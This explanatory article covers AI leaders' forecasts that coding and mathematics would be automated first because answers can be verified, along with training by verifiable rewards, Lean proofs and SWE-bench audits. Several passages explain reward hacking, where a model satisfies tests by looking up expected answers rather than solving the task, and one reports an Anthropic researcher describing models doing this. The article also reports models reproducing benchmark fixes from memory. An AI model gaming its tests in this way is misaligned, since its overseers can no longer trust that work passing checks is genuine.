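# Predictions by AI company leaders that coding and mathematics would be automated first because answers can be checked

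## How a checkable answer becomes a training signal

Between 2024 and 2026, the heads and researchers of several leading AI companies predicted that software development and mathematics would be the first skilled work that AI automates. Their companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, build large language models, which are programs that learn from huge amounts of text and that people use to answer questions, write code and carry out tasks on a computer. Many of these people said this was because a computer can check the work in these two fields. It can run code against tests, compare the answer to a mathematics problem with a known solution, or go through a proof step by step if the proof is in a suitable language. A company can therefore get verdicts of right or wrong automatically, millions of times over, and train a model on those verdicts.

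The training method behind this reasoning is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task, receives a score, and changes so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. For chatbots, the score usually came from a second model, the reward model, which learned from people's comparisons of pairs of answers to predict which one they would prefer. *Tulu 3* (2024), a training recipe from the Allen Institute for AI, replaced the reward model with a verifier, a fixed procedure that tests whether an answer is correct. A correct answer earned a set reward (10 in its experiments) and any other answer earned zero. The recipe's developers named this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Nathan Lambert, one of them, recalled on the Latent Space podcast episode *The RLVR Revolution* (2025) that the working name was "RL from Ground Truths". They dropped it because code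 has no answer key, although a computer can check it.

### A coding problem with tests

*RL for Autonomous Coding* (Chowdhery, 2025), the written version of a talk, gives the example of writing a function that returns the square of a number. The verifier is a set of four unit tests, which are small automatic checks: 0 must give 0, 2 must give 4, 3 must give 9 and −3 must give 9. A function that multiplies the number by itself passes all four, while one that doubles the number passes the first two and fails at 3, where it returns 6.

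Training begins with many attempts at the same task. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the attempts differ. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), in which the Chinese company DeepSeek set out its method in detail, took 16 attempts per question. Say that four of the 16 multiply the number by itself and the other twelve double it. The verifier runs them all and gives 1 to each attempt that passes and 0 to each that fails. (DeepSeek added a further reward for correct formatting, which does not matter here.) The training program then compares each attempt with its group:

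advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation, which measures how widely the rewards spread, is about 0.43. Each passing attempt therefore gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failing one about −0.58. The program adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the passing attempts more probable and the failing ones less so. It also limits the size of each update and penalizes the model for drifting too far from an earlier copy of itself. The next time the task comes up, perhaps six attempts in 16 will pass. DeepSeek repeated this cycle 10,400 times, with 32 questions each time.

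If all 16 attempts fail, every reward equals the average, so the update favours none of them. The same happens if all 16 pass, as they would if a current model attempted anything as easy as squaring a number. Barber and Denain questioned 18 people in the industry in early 2026 for a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI. Several said that a useful task needs a pass rate of at least 2 or 3 percent, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. The method therefore strengthens what a model can already do occasionally. DeepSeek noted that its starting model had been trained on a lot of mathematics and code, so it could produce plausible solutions from the start.

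Tests also cover only what their writer thought of. A function that calculates nothing and just looks up the four expected answers in a table would pass all four tests and earn the full reward, and training would then make such tricks more common. Satisfying the verifier without doing the task it was meant to test is called reward hacking. Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher, described models doing almost exactly this in the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's *Is RL + LLMs enough for AGI?* (2025). The people Barber and Denain questioned, most of whom build or buy training tasks, put resistance to such cheating first among the qualities of a good task. One of them also noted that many solutions can pass the same tests even though some are much better engineered than others.

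In real software work, a large program's tests may also take a long time to run. *DeepSeek-R1* gives this as the reason DeepSeek did little large-scale reinforcement learning on software engineering, and reports no great improvement there over the company's previous model. OpenAI (2025), however, stated in a May 2025 addendum to the safety documentation of its o3 model that it had trained codex-1, the model behind its coding agent Codex, by reinforcement learning on real-world coding tasks.

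### Answer keys and proof checkers

For a mathematics problem with a numerical answer, the verifier is even simpler. The prompt tells the model to put its final answer in a box, and a short program compares the number in the box with the key. The rest of the process is the same. DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero this way on mathematics, code and logic, without showing it solutions written by humans. Its accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent during training. This is good evidence that a company can train a model on problems whose answers it can check. *Tulu 3* reported a much smaller and narrower gain. Its 8-billion-parameter model improved from 84.3 to 87.6 percent on school word problems, a kind of problem it had trained on with a verifier, but stayed at 83.9 percent on a programming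 benchmark, for which it had no such training.

Training with an answer key checks only the final answer, so a faulty argument that reaches the right number earns full reward. An answer key also doesn't help with proofs, which make up most of advanced mathematics. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2025) points out that a program can match a short answer against a reference answer but can't check a long proof this way, because two correct proofs may differ in almost every line.

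Lean, a programming language and proof checker, avoids this problem. Someone writes the statement in Lean, the model writes a proof in Lean, and Lean's core program, the kernel, checks whether the proof is valid. *Leanabell-Prover* (2025) again uses a pass-or-fail training signal, rewarding the model if Lean accepts the whole proof and penalising it if Lean finds a critical error, such as a goal left unproved. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which builds a proof one step at a time and loses a point for each step. This penalty favours short proofs.

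AlphaProof needed far more Lean problems than people had written, so Hubert and colleagues trained a language model to translate ordinary problems into Lean, a process called formalization. The model turned about 1 million problems into some 80 million Lean statements. Many of the translations may have been unfaithful, but this did no harm in training, since even a garbled statement can be proved or disproved. It does matter to a mathematician who wants an answer to the original question, because Lean's kernel checks only that the proof establishes the Lean statement. A person still has to judge whether that statement expresses the original question.

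### Work without a test

An essay has no expected output, answer key or proof checker to grade it against. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a model whose programming answers were checked with a compiler and test cases, while its creative writing was scored by a reward model. DeepSeek found that such scores became easier to exploit as training went on. For tasks without a reliable signal, its later R1 model learned from human-made examples and had only a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning.

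Since then researchers have tried to make the opinion more systematic, often by using a rubric, a list of separate criteria that a judging model marks one at a time. *Beyond Score Prediction* (2026) uses rubrics for feedback on essays, on the ground that no single yes-or-no rule can settle whether feedback is good. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) applies them to creative writing, and even its evaluation relies partly on a model's judgment, with GPT-5.2 as the judge on two of its benchmarks. Will Brown, head of applied research at the company Prime Intellect, called boxed answers and test cases "the easy case" in his 2026 talk *Reinforcement Learning without Verifiable Rewards*. He said most real tasks look more like writing a report or handling a customer's refund. A company can train a model on those too, but the signal is weaker and easier to cheat.

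### From a verifier to a date

The leaders' argument leads from this method to a forecast by four links:

1. An automatic procedure can check the result of the task.
2. So a company can train a model on the task.
3. So AI will automate the task before other skilled work.
4. So this will happen by a stated date.

A speaker may make one of these claims without making the next. *DeepSeek-R1* predicts that machines will surpass people at any task a verifier can evaluate, but gives no year. In 2025 the researcher Jason Wei proposed a rule that the easier a task is to check, the easier it is to train on. His rule mainly concerns the step from checking to training. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also gave a timeline. In Patel's February 2026 interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he said he was very confident about tasks that can be verified, and expected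 AI to manage end-to-end coding in one or two years.

The claim about order has the weakest support. Code and mathematics did come first, as the people Barber and Denain questioned agreed. But finding the cheapest flat on a rental site or building a table in a spreadsheet is also easy to check, and companies began training on such office tasks in quantity only later. One founder attributed this to AI companies looking for work that is both valuable and quantifiable. Coding is a huge market, and mathematics problems are cheap to produce because they need no simulated software around them. So checkability may have been necessary for the early start but not its only cause. Amodei told Patel that training on checkable tasks already improves models at uncheckable ones. If that effect is strong, code may lead other work only briefly.

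The cycle of attempts and rewards doesn't show how many years it will take to automate a task, so anyone who predicts a date has to base it on something else, such as how quickly earlier scores rose.

### What "coding is automated" can mean

Amodei complained in the same interview that people had repeatedly misunderstood his predictions about code, and he distinguished between increasingly strong claims. AI may write 90 percent of the lines of code, or all of them. It may do 90 percent, and later 100 percent, of end-to-end software tasks, which include setting up systems, testing features and writing memos as well as code. Beyond that, demand for software engineers may fall by 90 percent.

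A hypothetical job shows how much these claims differ. Suppose an engineer needs ten hours to add a feature to a program. Writing the code takes two hours. The other eight go to finding out what the customer wants, reading the existing code, setting up the system, testing, answering a colleague's review and writing the documentation. Suppose also that a model does its share instantly and without mistakes.

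| What AI does | Engineer's hours left | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of the lines | 8.2 | 1.22 times |
| 100% of the lines | 8 | 1.25 times |
| 90% of the end-to-end work | 1 | 10 times |
| 100% of the end-to-end work | 0 | No limit on this job |

If an engineer spends two hours of a ten-hour job writing code, a model that writes 90 percent of the code saves 1.8 hours. If the engineer then spends half an hour reading what the model wrote, the job takes 8.7 hours and goes only 15 percent faster. If the reading takes 1.8 hours, the job goes no faster at all. This is an example of Amdahl's law, which says that the part of a job that stays slow limits how much anyone can gain by speeding up the rest. Amodei cited the law himself and put the total speed-up from coding models at perhaps 15 to 20 percent, at a time when, he said, AI was already writing 90 percent of the code at Anthropic. The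 hours in this example are invented, so they don't confirm his estimate, but they show that his two figures are compatible.

The table has no row for the fall in demand for engineers because that fall does not follow from the hours. If software becomes ten times cheaper to make, customers may order more of it, and Amodei expected engineers to move to higher-level work even after AI does all of today's tasks. A percentage of lines is also ambiguous. It may count only merged code, which a team has accepted into its shared code base, or it may include scripts that someone runs once and throws away, and it may describe one company or the whole industry. Patel also objected that compilers, the programs that turn code into machine instructions, have long written "all the lines of software" in a sense, and nobody takes that as a measure of productivity.

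### How to judge a forecast

In May 2025, Patel said he regretted not recording his guests' predictions a year earlier. Trenton Bricken, the other Anthropic researcher in the conversation, replied, "Hold us accountable." Holding them accountable fairly takes five pieces of information.

- **Exact words.** A forecast about lines of code succeeds or fails on lines of code, whatever the headlines made of it. If the speaker later explains that he meant something narrower, that is a new statement with its own date.
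- **Date.** This is the day on which the speaker said it, since a prediction is worth less once the result is nearly in.
- **Reason given.** A correct forecast supports the argument from checkability only if the speaker relied on that argument, and even then the outcome may have had other causes.
- **Due date.** A range such as "three to six months" falls due at its far end. A claim without any date cannot fail on time, and counts only as a claim about order.
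- **Result.** Independent measurements weigh more than a company's count of its own work, and success inside one company does not settle a claim about the industry.

Forecasts with deadlines after December 2026 remain open, including Amodei's "one or two years" for end-to-end coding, which runs to February 2028.

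## 2024: the first statements and the first results

In November 2024, the podcaster Lex Fridman asked Dario Amodei how AI would change programming. Amodei expected it to be one of the areas that changed fastest and gave two reasons, one of which was unrelated to checking answers (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Dario Amodei*).

Amodei thought AI would disrupt agriculture too, but that this would take longer because farming is so remote from the people making the models. Programming, by contrast, is the everyday work of many employees at Anthropic and its competitors, so they notice errors in a model's code and can use the code that works. This would speed up the automation of programming even if nobody could test a program automatically.

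The other reason was that a model can "close the loop" on code by writing a program, running it and looking at the result. Amodei said this helps both in training and in use. In training, the results determine the rewards. In use, a model that has written a faulty function can run it, read the error message, change the line and run it again, without any change to its weights. Amodei contrasted this with hardware and biology. Earlier in the conversation, he had hoped that AI might shrink a clinical trial from 5,000 people to 500 and cut enrolment time from a year to two months. Even that trial would take months to produce a result, while the tests for a small program take seconds.

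His answer covered only code. He gave it after coding scores had already jumped, so his claim about the order of automation partly described a change already under way. In February 2026 he told the Dwarkesh Podcast that he did not know whether he would have predicted "the specific direction of code" three years earlier.

### A forecast with a number

Amodei also forecast scores on SWE-bench, a benchmark made of real repair tasks from open-source software. He said the best models scored 3 or 4 percent at the start of 2024 and Anthropic's updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 50 percent in October. Early in the interview he said models would probably reach 90 percent in another year, which would be November 2025. About two hours later he said they would reach at least 90 percent in another ten months, which would be September 2025.

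Checkable answers gave him a reason to expect progress, but he got the dates by extending a curve of past scores. He expected the curve to flatten soon, since a score can't exceed 100 percent. On a symmetrical S-shaped curve, a score that takes ten months to climb from 3 to 50 percent takes another ten to reach 97, so 90 percent was a fairly cautious extrapolation. It still depended on the second half of the problems being solved about as quickly as the first.

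Amodei hedged both forecasts, and complained in advance about people on Twitter who would quote the numbers without the caveats. He was much more conservative about jobs than about scores. He guessed that in 2026 or 2027 AI would be able to do the narrow task of writing code that most programmers do, but he expected people to keep a huge role in programming for perhaps two to four years. He argued that if AI did 80 percent of a programmer's job, the remaining parts, such as designing the overall system, would grow to fill the working day. He compared this to word processors, which made documents easy to produce and let people concentrate on the ideas. Four months later he made the better-known forecast that AI would soon write 90 percent of code, which *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming* (Fore, 2025) reported as a warning to software developers.

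### Szegedy's superhuman mathematician

The forecast for mathematics is older and came from a researcher rather than the head of a company. In 2020 Christian Szegedy, then at Google, argued that since computers had surpassed people at chess in the 1990s and at Go in the 2010s, they should surpass people at proving theorems by 2030. According to *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), a paper on mathematical discovery with AI, listeners took this for a joke because he had only two data points.

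Fixed rules determine whether a Lean proof is valid, just as they determine who has won a game of chess or Go. A program can therefore learn these games by playing against itself. Amodei gave Fridman the example of AlphaGo Zero, a Google DeepMind program that went from no ability at Go to above human level without any human games to learn from. In self-play, a Go program always has an opponent of its own strength, but a theorem prover has no opponent and needs somebody to produce problems at the right level of difficulty.

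Szegedy later became a founding scientist at Elon Musk's xAI, then left to work on formal mathematics. At some point he also moved his predicted date earlier. According to the summary of a May 2026 podcast episode, The Information Bottleneck's *Inside xAI, and the Bet on AI Math*, he bet the AI researcher François Chollet that AI would be a superhuman mathematician by 2026. The summary doesn't include the bet's date or terms, so the bet can't count as a dated forecast from 2024, and it is hard to say how bold it was.

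The programme notes to the TWIML AI Podcast's *Autoformalization and Verifiable Superintelligence with Christian Szegedy* (2025) describe formal systems as a source of verifiable data for training models that surpass human scientists in particular fields. Szegedy also argues that formal checking would let people rely on a machine's proof without reading it. According to Audible's summary of the 2026 episode *Inside xAI, and the Bet on AI Math*, programs could likewise come with a proof that they work. Of the people who made forecasts about mathematics this early, Szegedy relied most directly on checkability, though the evidence for this dates from 2025 and 2026. He based his original date of 2030 on the pattern in games.

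In *The Shape of Math To Come* (2025), the mathematician Alex Kontorovich explained why even a small error rate makes long arguments hard to trust. Suppose a model gets 99.99 percent of its reasoning steps right. The chance that an argument contains no error is about 90 percent for 1,000 steps (0.9999^1000) and about 37 percent for 10,000. A proof checker finds the bad step, and the model can try again.

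Even when Lean accepts a proof, the Lean statement may not be the one the mathematician meant. In *How will autoproving impact math?* (Huschenbeth, 2026), an online discussion among Lean users, Kontorovich relayed Szegedy's answer, which is to test a formalized theory by whether, over time, it allows people to prove everything they want to be true and nothing more. For example, if someone defined prime numbers in Lean so that 1 counted as a prime, 6 would be both 2 × 3 and 1 × 2 × 3, and nobody could prove that every whole number above 1 has a unique factorization into primes. That failure would expose the bad definition. The test works well for definitions that thousands of later proofs depend on, but less well for a new theorem that nothing else uses yet. Huschenbeth replied that mathematicians would still have to verify the formalized statements.

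In the spring and summer of 2026, most accounts still placed the superhuman AI mathematician in the future. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reported in April that some AI results matched discoveries in professional journals, but that none was a world-beating breakthrough on its own. Thang Luong of Google DeepMind told *Nature* (Castelvecchi, 2026) that he hoped AI and mathematicians might jointly win a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, by 2030. In July, after an AI model helped to find a counterexample to a long-standing conjecture, Fortune (2026) reported the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's view that the result showed the potential to reach Szegedy's supermathematician eventually. *Calabi-Yau at 50* already treats 2030 as a conservative date. The bet on 2026 runs to the end of December and depends far more on the mathematical results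 of the summer and autumn than on anything from 2024.

### Silver at the Mathematical Olympiad

The main result behind the mathematical forecasts in 2024 came from the International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual contest in which school students attempt six very hard problems over two days. Google DeepMind announced in *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) that two of its systems had together solved four of the six problems. AlphaProof, which writes proofs in Lean, solved two algebra problems and one in number theory, including the hardest problem, which only five contestants solved. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem 19 seconds after receiving it in formal language. Each problem is worth seven points, so the total was 28 out of 42, one point below the threshold for gold.

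Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, and Joseph Myers, who chaired the committee that selected the problems, scored Google DeepMind's solutions under the contest's rules. The students had two sessions of four and a half hours, but the systems took minutes for one problem and up to three days for others. Semafor noted at the time that the systems had missed the contest's time limit.

AlphaProof used Lean's feedback to train both before and during the contest. For weeks beforehand, it worked through millions of problems, and each proof that Lean accepted helped it solve harder ones. During the contest, it generated variations of each problem, proved what it could, learned from those proofs and returned to the original. Lean can check a proof without being given the answer, so AlphaProof could train on newly generated problems that had no answer key.

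People translated the six contest problems into Lean by hand before the automatic part of the check began. Translation errors had been harmless in training, but in the contest a correct proof of the wrong statement would have earned no points.

AlphaProof did not solve either of the two combinatorics problems, which concern counting and arrangement. Lean can check combinatorics proofs just as it checks algebra proofs, so a verifier was clearly not enough by itself. Google DeepMind published the full method in *Nature* in November 2025. The Japanese version of the journal's press release, on Nature Asia, also mentioned that the researchers had found limits on other kinds of hard problems.

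In the 2024 announcement, Google DeepMind said that a critical advantage of formal languages is that a computer can verify proofs written in them, but it didn't predict that AI would replace mathematicians or give a date for that. It looked forward to mathematicians using AI tools to explore hypotheses and finish the time-consuming parts of proofs. By the summer of 2025, the company's score had risen to 35, enough for gold.

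### o1 and o3

In September 2024, OpenAI released the first version of o1, a reasoning model trained by reinforcement learning to write out a long chain of thought before answering. Amodei told Fridman that o1 was a sign of rapid gains in graduate-level mathematics, physics and biology, and that reasoning models from other companies were starting to reach the level of a professional or someone with a PhD.

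Amodei also used biology, which is on that list, as an example of a field where a model can't test its own work and use the result to improve it. A biology exam question can have a set answer that a program can check instantly, but a new hypothesis about a disease needs an experiment. High exam scores are therefore weak evidence of how well a model can develop such hypotheses.

o1 also supported the argument from checkability less directly than AlphaProof did. Outsiders could see what it scored, but OpenAI did not publish what it had rewarded in training. A reader in 2024 could guess that verifiers had played a large part. DeepSeek's account of R1 in early 2025 was the first detailed public evidence that rewards from a verifier could produce a model of this kind.

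OpenAI announced o3, the successor to o1, in December 2024. The company's later audit of SWE-bench Verified, a reviewed set of 500 SWE-bench problems, gives some evidence of o3's coding ability. OpenAI ran o3 on the set 64 times and picked out 138 problems that the model did not solve consistently. If there were no others, o3 reliably solved the remaining 362, or 72.4 percent of the set, well above the 50 percent that Amodei had quoted for Claude.

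### What happened to the 90 percent

Each SWE-bench problem is a resolved bug report or request from one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the report and the code as it was before the fix, and has to change the code so that it passes two sets of tests, which the model never sees. The first set fails on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed. The second set checks that everything else still works.

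Researchers published the original benchmark in 2023, but some of its tests rejected correct repairs. OpenAI therefore had software engineers review 1,699 of the problems, three engineers to each, and kept 500. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), which OpenAI published three months before Amodei spoke to Fridman, lists the difficulty of accurately assessing generated code among the reasons such evaluation is hard.

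Amodei did not say which version of the benchmark he meant. The Verified set did not exist in January 2024, so if his October figure was for that set, some of the jump from 3 to 50 percent came from switching tests. OpenAI's later figures are all for the Verified set.

| When | Score | What it is | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | 3 to 4% | Best score | Lex Fridman Podcast |
| October 2024 | About 50% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Lex Fridman Podcast |
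| About August 2025 | 74.9% | Best score | OpenAI |
| September 2025 | At least 90% | Amodei's ten-month forecast | Lex Fridman Podcast |
| November 2025 | About 90% | Amodei's one-year forecast | Lex Fridman Podcast |
| February 2026 | 80.9% | Best score | OpenAI |

Both forecasts were wrong. The best score was still about nine points short three months after the later deadline, and it had risen only six points in half a year.

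Part of the reason was the benchmark, SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported a review of the 138 problems that o3 couldn't reliably solve, each checked by at least six engineers. At least 59.4 percent had serious faults in their tests or descriptions that made them extremely difficult or impossible even for a very capable model or person. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended that other companies do the same.

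The 59.4 percent applies only to problems that o3 had trouble with. It comes to 82 problems, or 16.4 percent of the benchmark's 500. A model that solved every other problem and none of these would score 83.6 percent, so the best models in early 2026 may have been close to the highest score they could fairly earn.

Some models had an unfair advantage because they remembered relevant material. GPT-5.2, a later OpenAI model, solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them required a parameter with a particular name, which the description didn't ask for, and the model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the project's release notes. OpenAI then used another model to question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, and found that all three could reproduce details of some problems or their original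 fixes from memory. A model that solved those 31 problems and all 418 that weren't considered almost impossible would still have scored only 89.8 percent.

The faulty tests lowered scores and the memorized answers raised them, so the miss doesn't show how good the models were at software engineering. OpenAI was auditing problems that its own model had failed, which gave it an interest in blaming the tests. But it published examples that anyone can inspect, and the research group Epoch AI now also labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

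### When a test rejects correct code

The audit found two main kinds of faulty test. In 35.5 percent of the audited problems, the tests were too narrow and accepted only one particular way of writing the solution. One problem was to make a diagram tool recognize the type labels in Python code. Its tests tried to load a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appeared nowhere in the description, so a correct solution that used a different name would fail. In another 18.8 percent, the tests were too wide and checked for things that were not in the description. One description covered a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests came from a change that had fixed three.

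These faults arose because a developer had written the tests for a particular fix, knowing what that fix looked like. When a benchmark uses the tests to judge other fixes, those fixes must also match the developer's incidental choices to pass.

Training with such a test teaches the model to guess function names. Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at the diagram problem and eight of them solve it, but only one of the eight happens to call the function `get_annotation` and so passes. The average reward is then 1/16, and by the formula that DeepSeek used, the passing attempt gets an advantage of about +3.87. The other seven correct solutions and the eight wrong ones each get about −0.26.

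A faulty test of this kind rejects correct work, which is the opposite of reward hacking, where the verifier accepts work it should reject. A test suite can make both mistakes, sometimes on the same problem. Lean is less likely to reject correct work, since it accepts any complete proof that follows its rules, however unusual.

Amodei was right that a model can run code and see the result, but the result is only as good as the tests. Running tests is easy, but writing ones that accept every correct solution and reject every wrong one took, in OpenAI's case, several rounds of work by experienced engineers, and the first round still let at least 82 faulty problems through. Verifiers are still useful for training, as models improved enormously on tests of this sort, but more of the checking depends on human work than the phrase "close the loop" suggests. OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark,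 SWE-bench Pro, in which it had found fewer signs of memorized answers. It also pointed to GDPval, whose tasks are written privately by experts and graded by trained reviewers, and called this expensive approach increasingly necessary.

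## March 2025: the forecast that AI would write 90 percent of code

Dario Amodei made his best-known forecast on 10 March 2025, in an interview with Michael Froman, president of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. Froman asked whether AI would let people do far more than before or leave everyone idle on a universal basic income. Amodei expected a complicated mix of the two and took programming as his example. According to the transcript, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he said that the world "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code" was not far away and added, "I think we'll be there in three to six months." He was more careful about the longer term, saying that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where AI writes essentially all of the code.

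The deadline for the first claim was 10 September 2025, and the deadline for the second was 10 March 2026. Only the first can be proved wrong, because the second was only about what "may" happen.

Amodei also said that programmers would still have to specify what the program is for, decide on the overall design, fit the new code to code that other people had written and judge whether the design was secure. He thought AI would make programmers more productive while such work remained. He expected AI to take over these "little islands" of human work eventually, in programming and in every other industry, but he gave no date.

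### A forecast without the usual reason

Amodei called programming one of the areas where AI was making the most progress, but he did not say this was because a computer can check code. He had given Lex Fridman that reason four months earlier, and he came close to it twice at the Council. When Froman asked about dangerous uses of AI, Amodei said that nobody can guarantee how a model will behave, whereas code allows formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification. Later an audience member asked what would happen if companies ran out of training data. Amodei answered that reasoning models, which learn from their own chains of thought, had so far worked mostly on mathematics and programming, and that extending the method to many other tasks would not be terribly difficult.

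He used neither remark to support the 90 percent forecast. The only basis he offered was "what we are finding", which presumably meant Anthropic's own experience. So whether the forecast came true is weak evidence about checkability. How soon AI writes 90 percent of code also depends on whether programmers have the tools, trust them and are allowed to use them at work.

The forecast was also bolder than the one he gave Fridman in November 2024, when he guessed that AI would be able to do most programmers' code-writing in 2026 or 2027. In March 2025 he predicted that AI would actually be writing nearly all the code within months. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) puts Claude's share of the company's merged code in the low single digits before February 2025. If that share was about 3 percent, it had to grow thirtyfold in seven months for the forecast to come true even at Anthropic.

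Some people repeated Amodei's forecast less carefully than he had worded it. Fore quoted the "may" correctly, but the caption under Amodei's photograph said he had predicted that AI would be writing all code in a year. The same month, an interviewer told Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that Amodei and one of Altman's colleagues had predicted something like 99 percent by the end of the year. Amodei had predicted 90 percent by September and used "may" in his prediction for the following March.

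### Zuckerberg's engineer

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had already predicted on Joe Rogan's podcast in January that Meta and its competitors would "probably in 2025" have an AI that could do the job of a mid-level engineer (Fortune, 2025). He said it would be very expensive to run at first.

A few weeks later, Zuckerberg made a weaker prediction to investors. On 29 January, in Meta's *Fourth Quarter 2024 Results Conference Call* (2025), he said he expected 2025 to be the year when it "becomes possible to build" an agent with the coding and problem-solving abilities of a good mid-level engineer. When an analyst asked about the year's products, he said he did not expect an AI engineer to be in very wide use that year, changing all of software development, and thought the much more dramatic change would come in 2026 and beyond (full transcript in Steiner, 2025, *Zuckerberg says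 he's focused on growing Facebook's 'cultural influence'*).

He told investors that Meta wanted such an agent because whichever company built it first would have an advantage in AI research, and because it might become a very large market. He didn't explain why he expected it in 2025 or mention tests or checking. Susan Li, Meta's finance chief, described more modest plans on the same call. She said Meta's coding assistant was already helping engineers write code faster, and she hoped the company's Llama models would begin to make code changes that update its tools automatically.

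A claim that something is "possible to build" is very hard to disprove, and there is no agreed test of a mid-level engineer. The stronger version, from Rogan's podcast, was probably wrong. A good mid-level engineer takes a task from start to finish, and in February 2026 even Amodei, who was optimistic about AI progress, thought end-to-end coding by AI was still one or two years away.

In April 2025, Zuckerberg said in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Mark Zuckerberg — AI will write most Meta code in 18 months* that he expected AI to be writing most of the code within 12 to 18 months, a range that ends in late October 2026. A reporter complained in Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg 'predicts' AI will write most of Meta's code* that the goalposts had moved since January. His January prediction was about an ability AI would have, while the April one was about the share of code it would write.

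Zuckerberg added that he meant an agent that takes a goal, runs tests, finds problems and improves the code, not autocomplete, which finishes a line while a programmer types. None of the other forecasts here came as close to the argument that coding would be automated first because its answers can be checked. But he was describing how the agent would work once Meta had it, and he did not say that Meta would use test results to train it.

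### Altman, Weil and a dissenter

In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, Altman gave no date and did not mention that code can be checked. He estimated that AI was probably already writing more than 50 percent of the code in many companies. He said the bigger change would come with agentic coding, in which a model carries out a whole task by itself, but that nobody was doing that "for real" yet. He said the model was holding it back, rather than the product, and that OpenAI needed "a little longer". He expected each engineer to do much more for a while, and thought that at some point the world might need fewer of them.

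If nobody was yet using agents seriously, most of Altman's 50 percent must have come from autocomplete and from answers that programmers copied out of a chatbot. By Anthropic's count, Claude was writing only a few percent of the company's merged code a few weeks earlier. Perhaps Altman was thinking of other companies, counting accepted suggestions, or just guessing. The gap is a reason not to compare one leader's percentage with another's.

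Kevin Weil, OpenAI's chief product officer, was the most specific about evidence. According to Business Today's *Not 2027, coding will be automated as early as* (2025), the hosts of the YouTube show *Overpowered* asked him about Anthropic's view that AI would automate coding by 2027. He said he would be surprised if it took that long. He pointed to rankings in competitive programming, where people race to solve short, precisely stated puzzles:

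- OpenAI's o1-preview was roughly the millionth best competitive programmer in the world, which he put in the top 2 to 3 percent of 30 to 40 million programmers.
- The full o1 was among the top 1,000.
- o3, which was still to come, was 175th, and the models after it were already better.

Weil concluded from this that in 2025 AI would pass people at competitive coding "forever", as computers had long ago at multiplication and more recently at chess. He then said the same of programming in general. That does not follow, because a contest puzzle is about as easy to check as a task can be and involves no customer, existing code or colleague reviewing the result. Weil also said that people would still have to decide which problems to solve. All his evidence came from coding that a computer can check, but he never argued that coding would be automated first for that reason. He expected automation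 before 2027.

Arvind Krishna, the head of IBM, disagreed with Amodei the day after the Council event. Fore reported Krishna's guess that AI could write 20 to 30 percent of code, not 90, because it suits some simple uses but there are as many complicated ones it doesn't suit. He set no deadline. AI was already producing more than 25 percent of new code at Google, so Krishna was in effect predicting that the industry would not go much further than Google had.

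### "Absolutely true"

Six months after the Council event, Amodei said that Claude was writing "70, 80, 90%" of the code at Anthropic. He added that people had thought his forecast was wrong because Anthropic had not fired 90 percent of its engineers. In October he told Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, that the forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and at a number of companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether that meant 90 percent of all the code at Anthropic, Amodei said it was true "on many teams" but "not uniformly".

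Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, collected these remarks that autumn in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* and concluded that the forecast had probably not come true. He read it generously, as a claim about Anthropic alone, and estimated that AI wrote about 90 percent of the merged lines on a minority of Anthropic's teams but about 50 percent across the company.

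Both figures could be right, with AI writing 90 percent of the code on many teams but 50 percent across Anthropic. For example, if the teams at 90 percent produce a third of the company's merged code, the average is 50 percent when AI writes about 30 percent of the rest.

Greenblatt also thought the share would be closer to 90 percent than 50 if it included all code of any use, such as scripts that somebody runs once. For example, Claude might write 500 of the 1,000 lines that Anthropic's engineers merge in some period, and another 4,000 lines of scripts that people use for one experiment and delete. It would then have written 4,500 of 5,000 lines, or 90 percent, though people would still have written half of the merged code.

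He set out rules for what should count:

- Code that employees might have written themselves counts, even if they would never have found the time without AI.
- Code that a model produces during reinforcement learning does not count. DeepSeek's training run produced over 5 million attempts at its questions, and at an AI company such output could swamp everything that people write.
- Synthetic data, meaning text or code that a model generates for training, does not count.
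- Scripts that nobody merges probably don't count, mainly because they are hard to measure.

The second and third rules are clearly sensible. The fourth is more debatable, but Greenblatt argued that people who talk about how much code an engineer has written usually mean merged code. Most of Amodei's audience probably understood him that way too.

Greenblatt's 50 percent is an informed outsider's estimate based on limited evidence. He relied on Amodei's public remarks, other sources and private conversations with Anthropic employees, and he had no count from the company's code base. He rejected one employee's public claim that the figure was 90 percent. His estimate could easily be ten points too high or too low, but the forecast would still be wrong.

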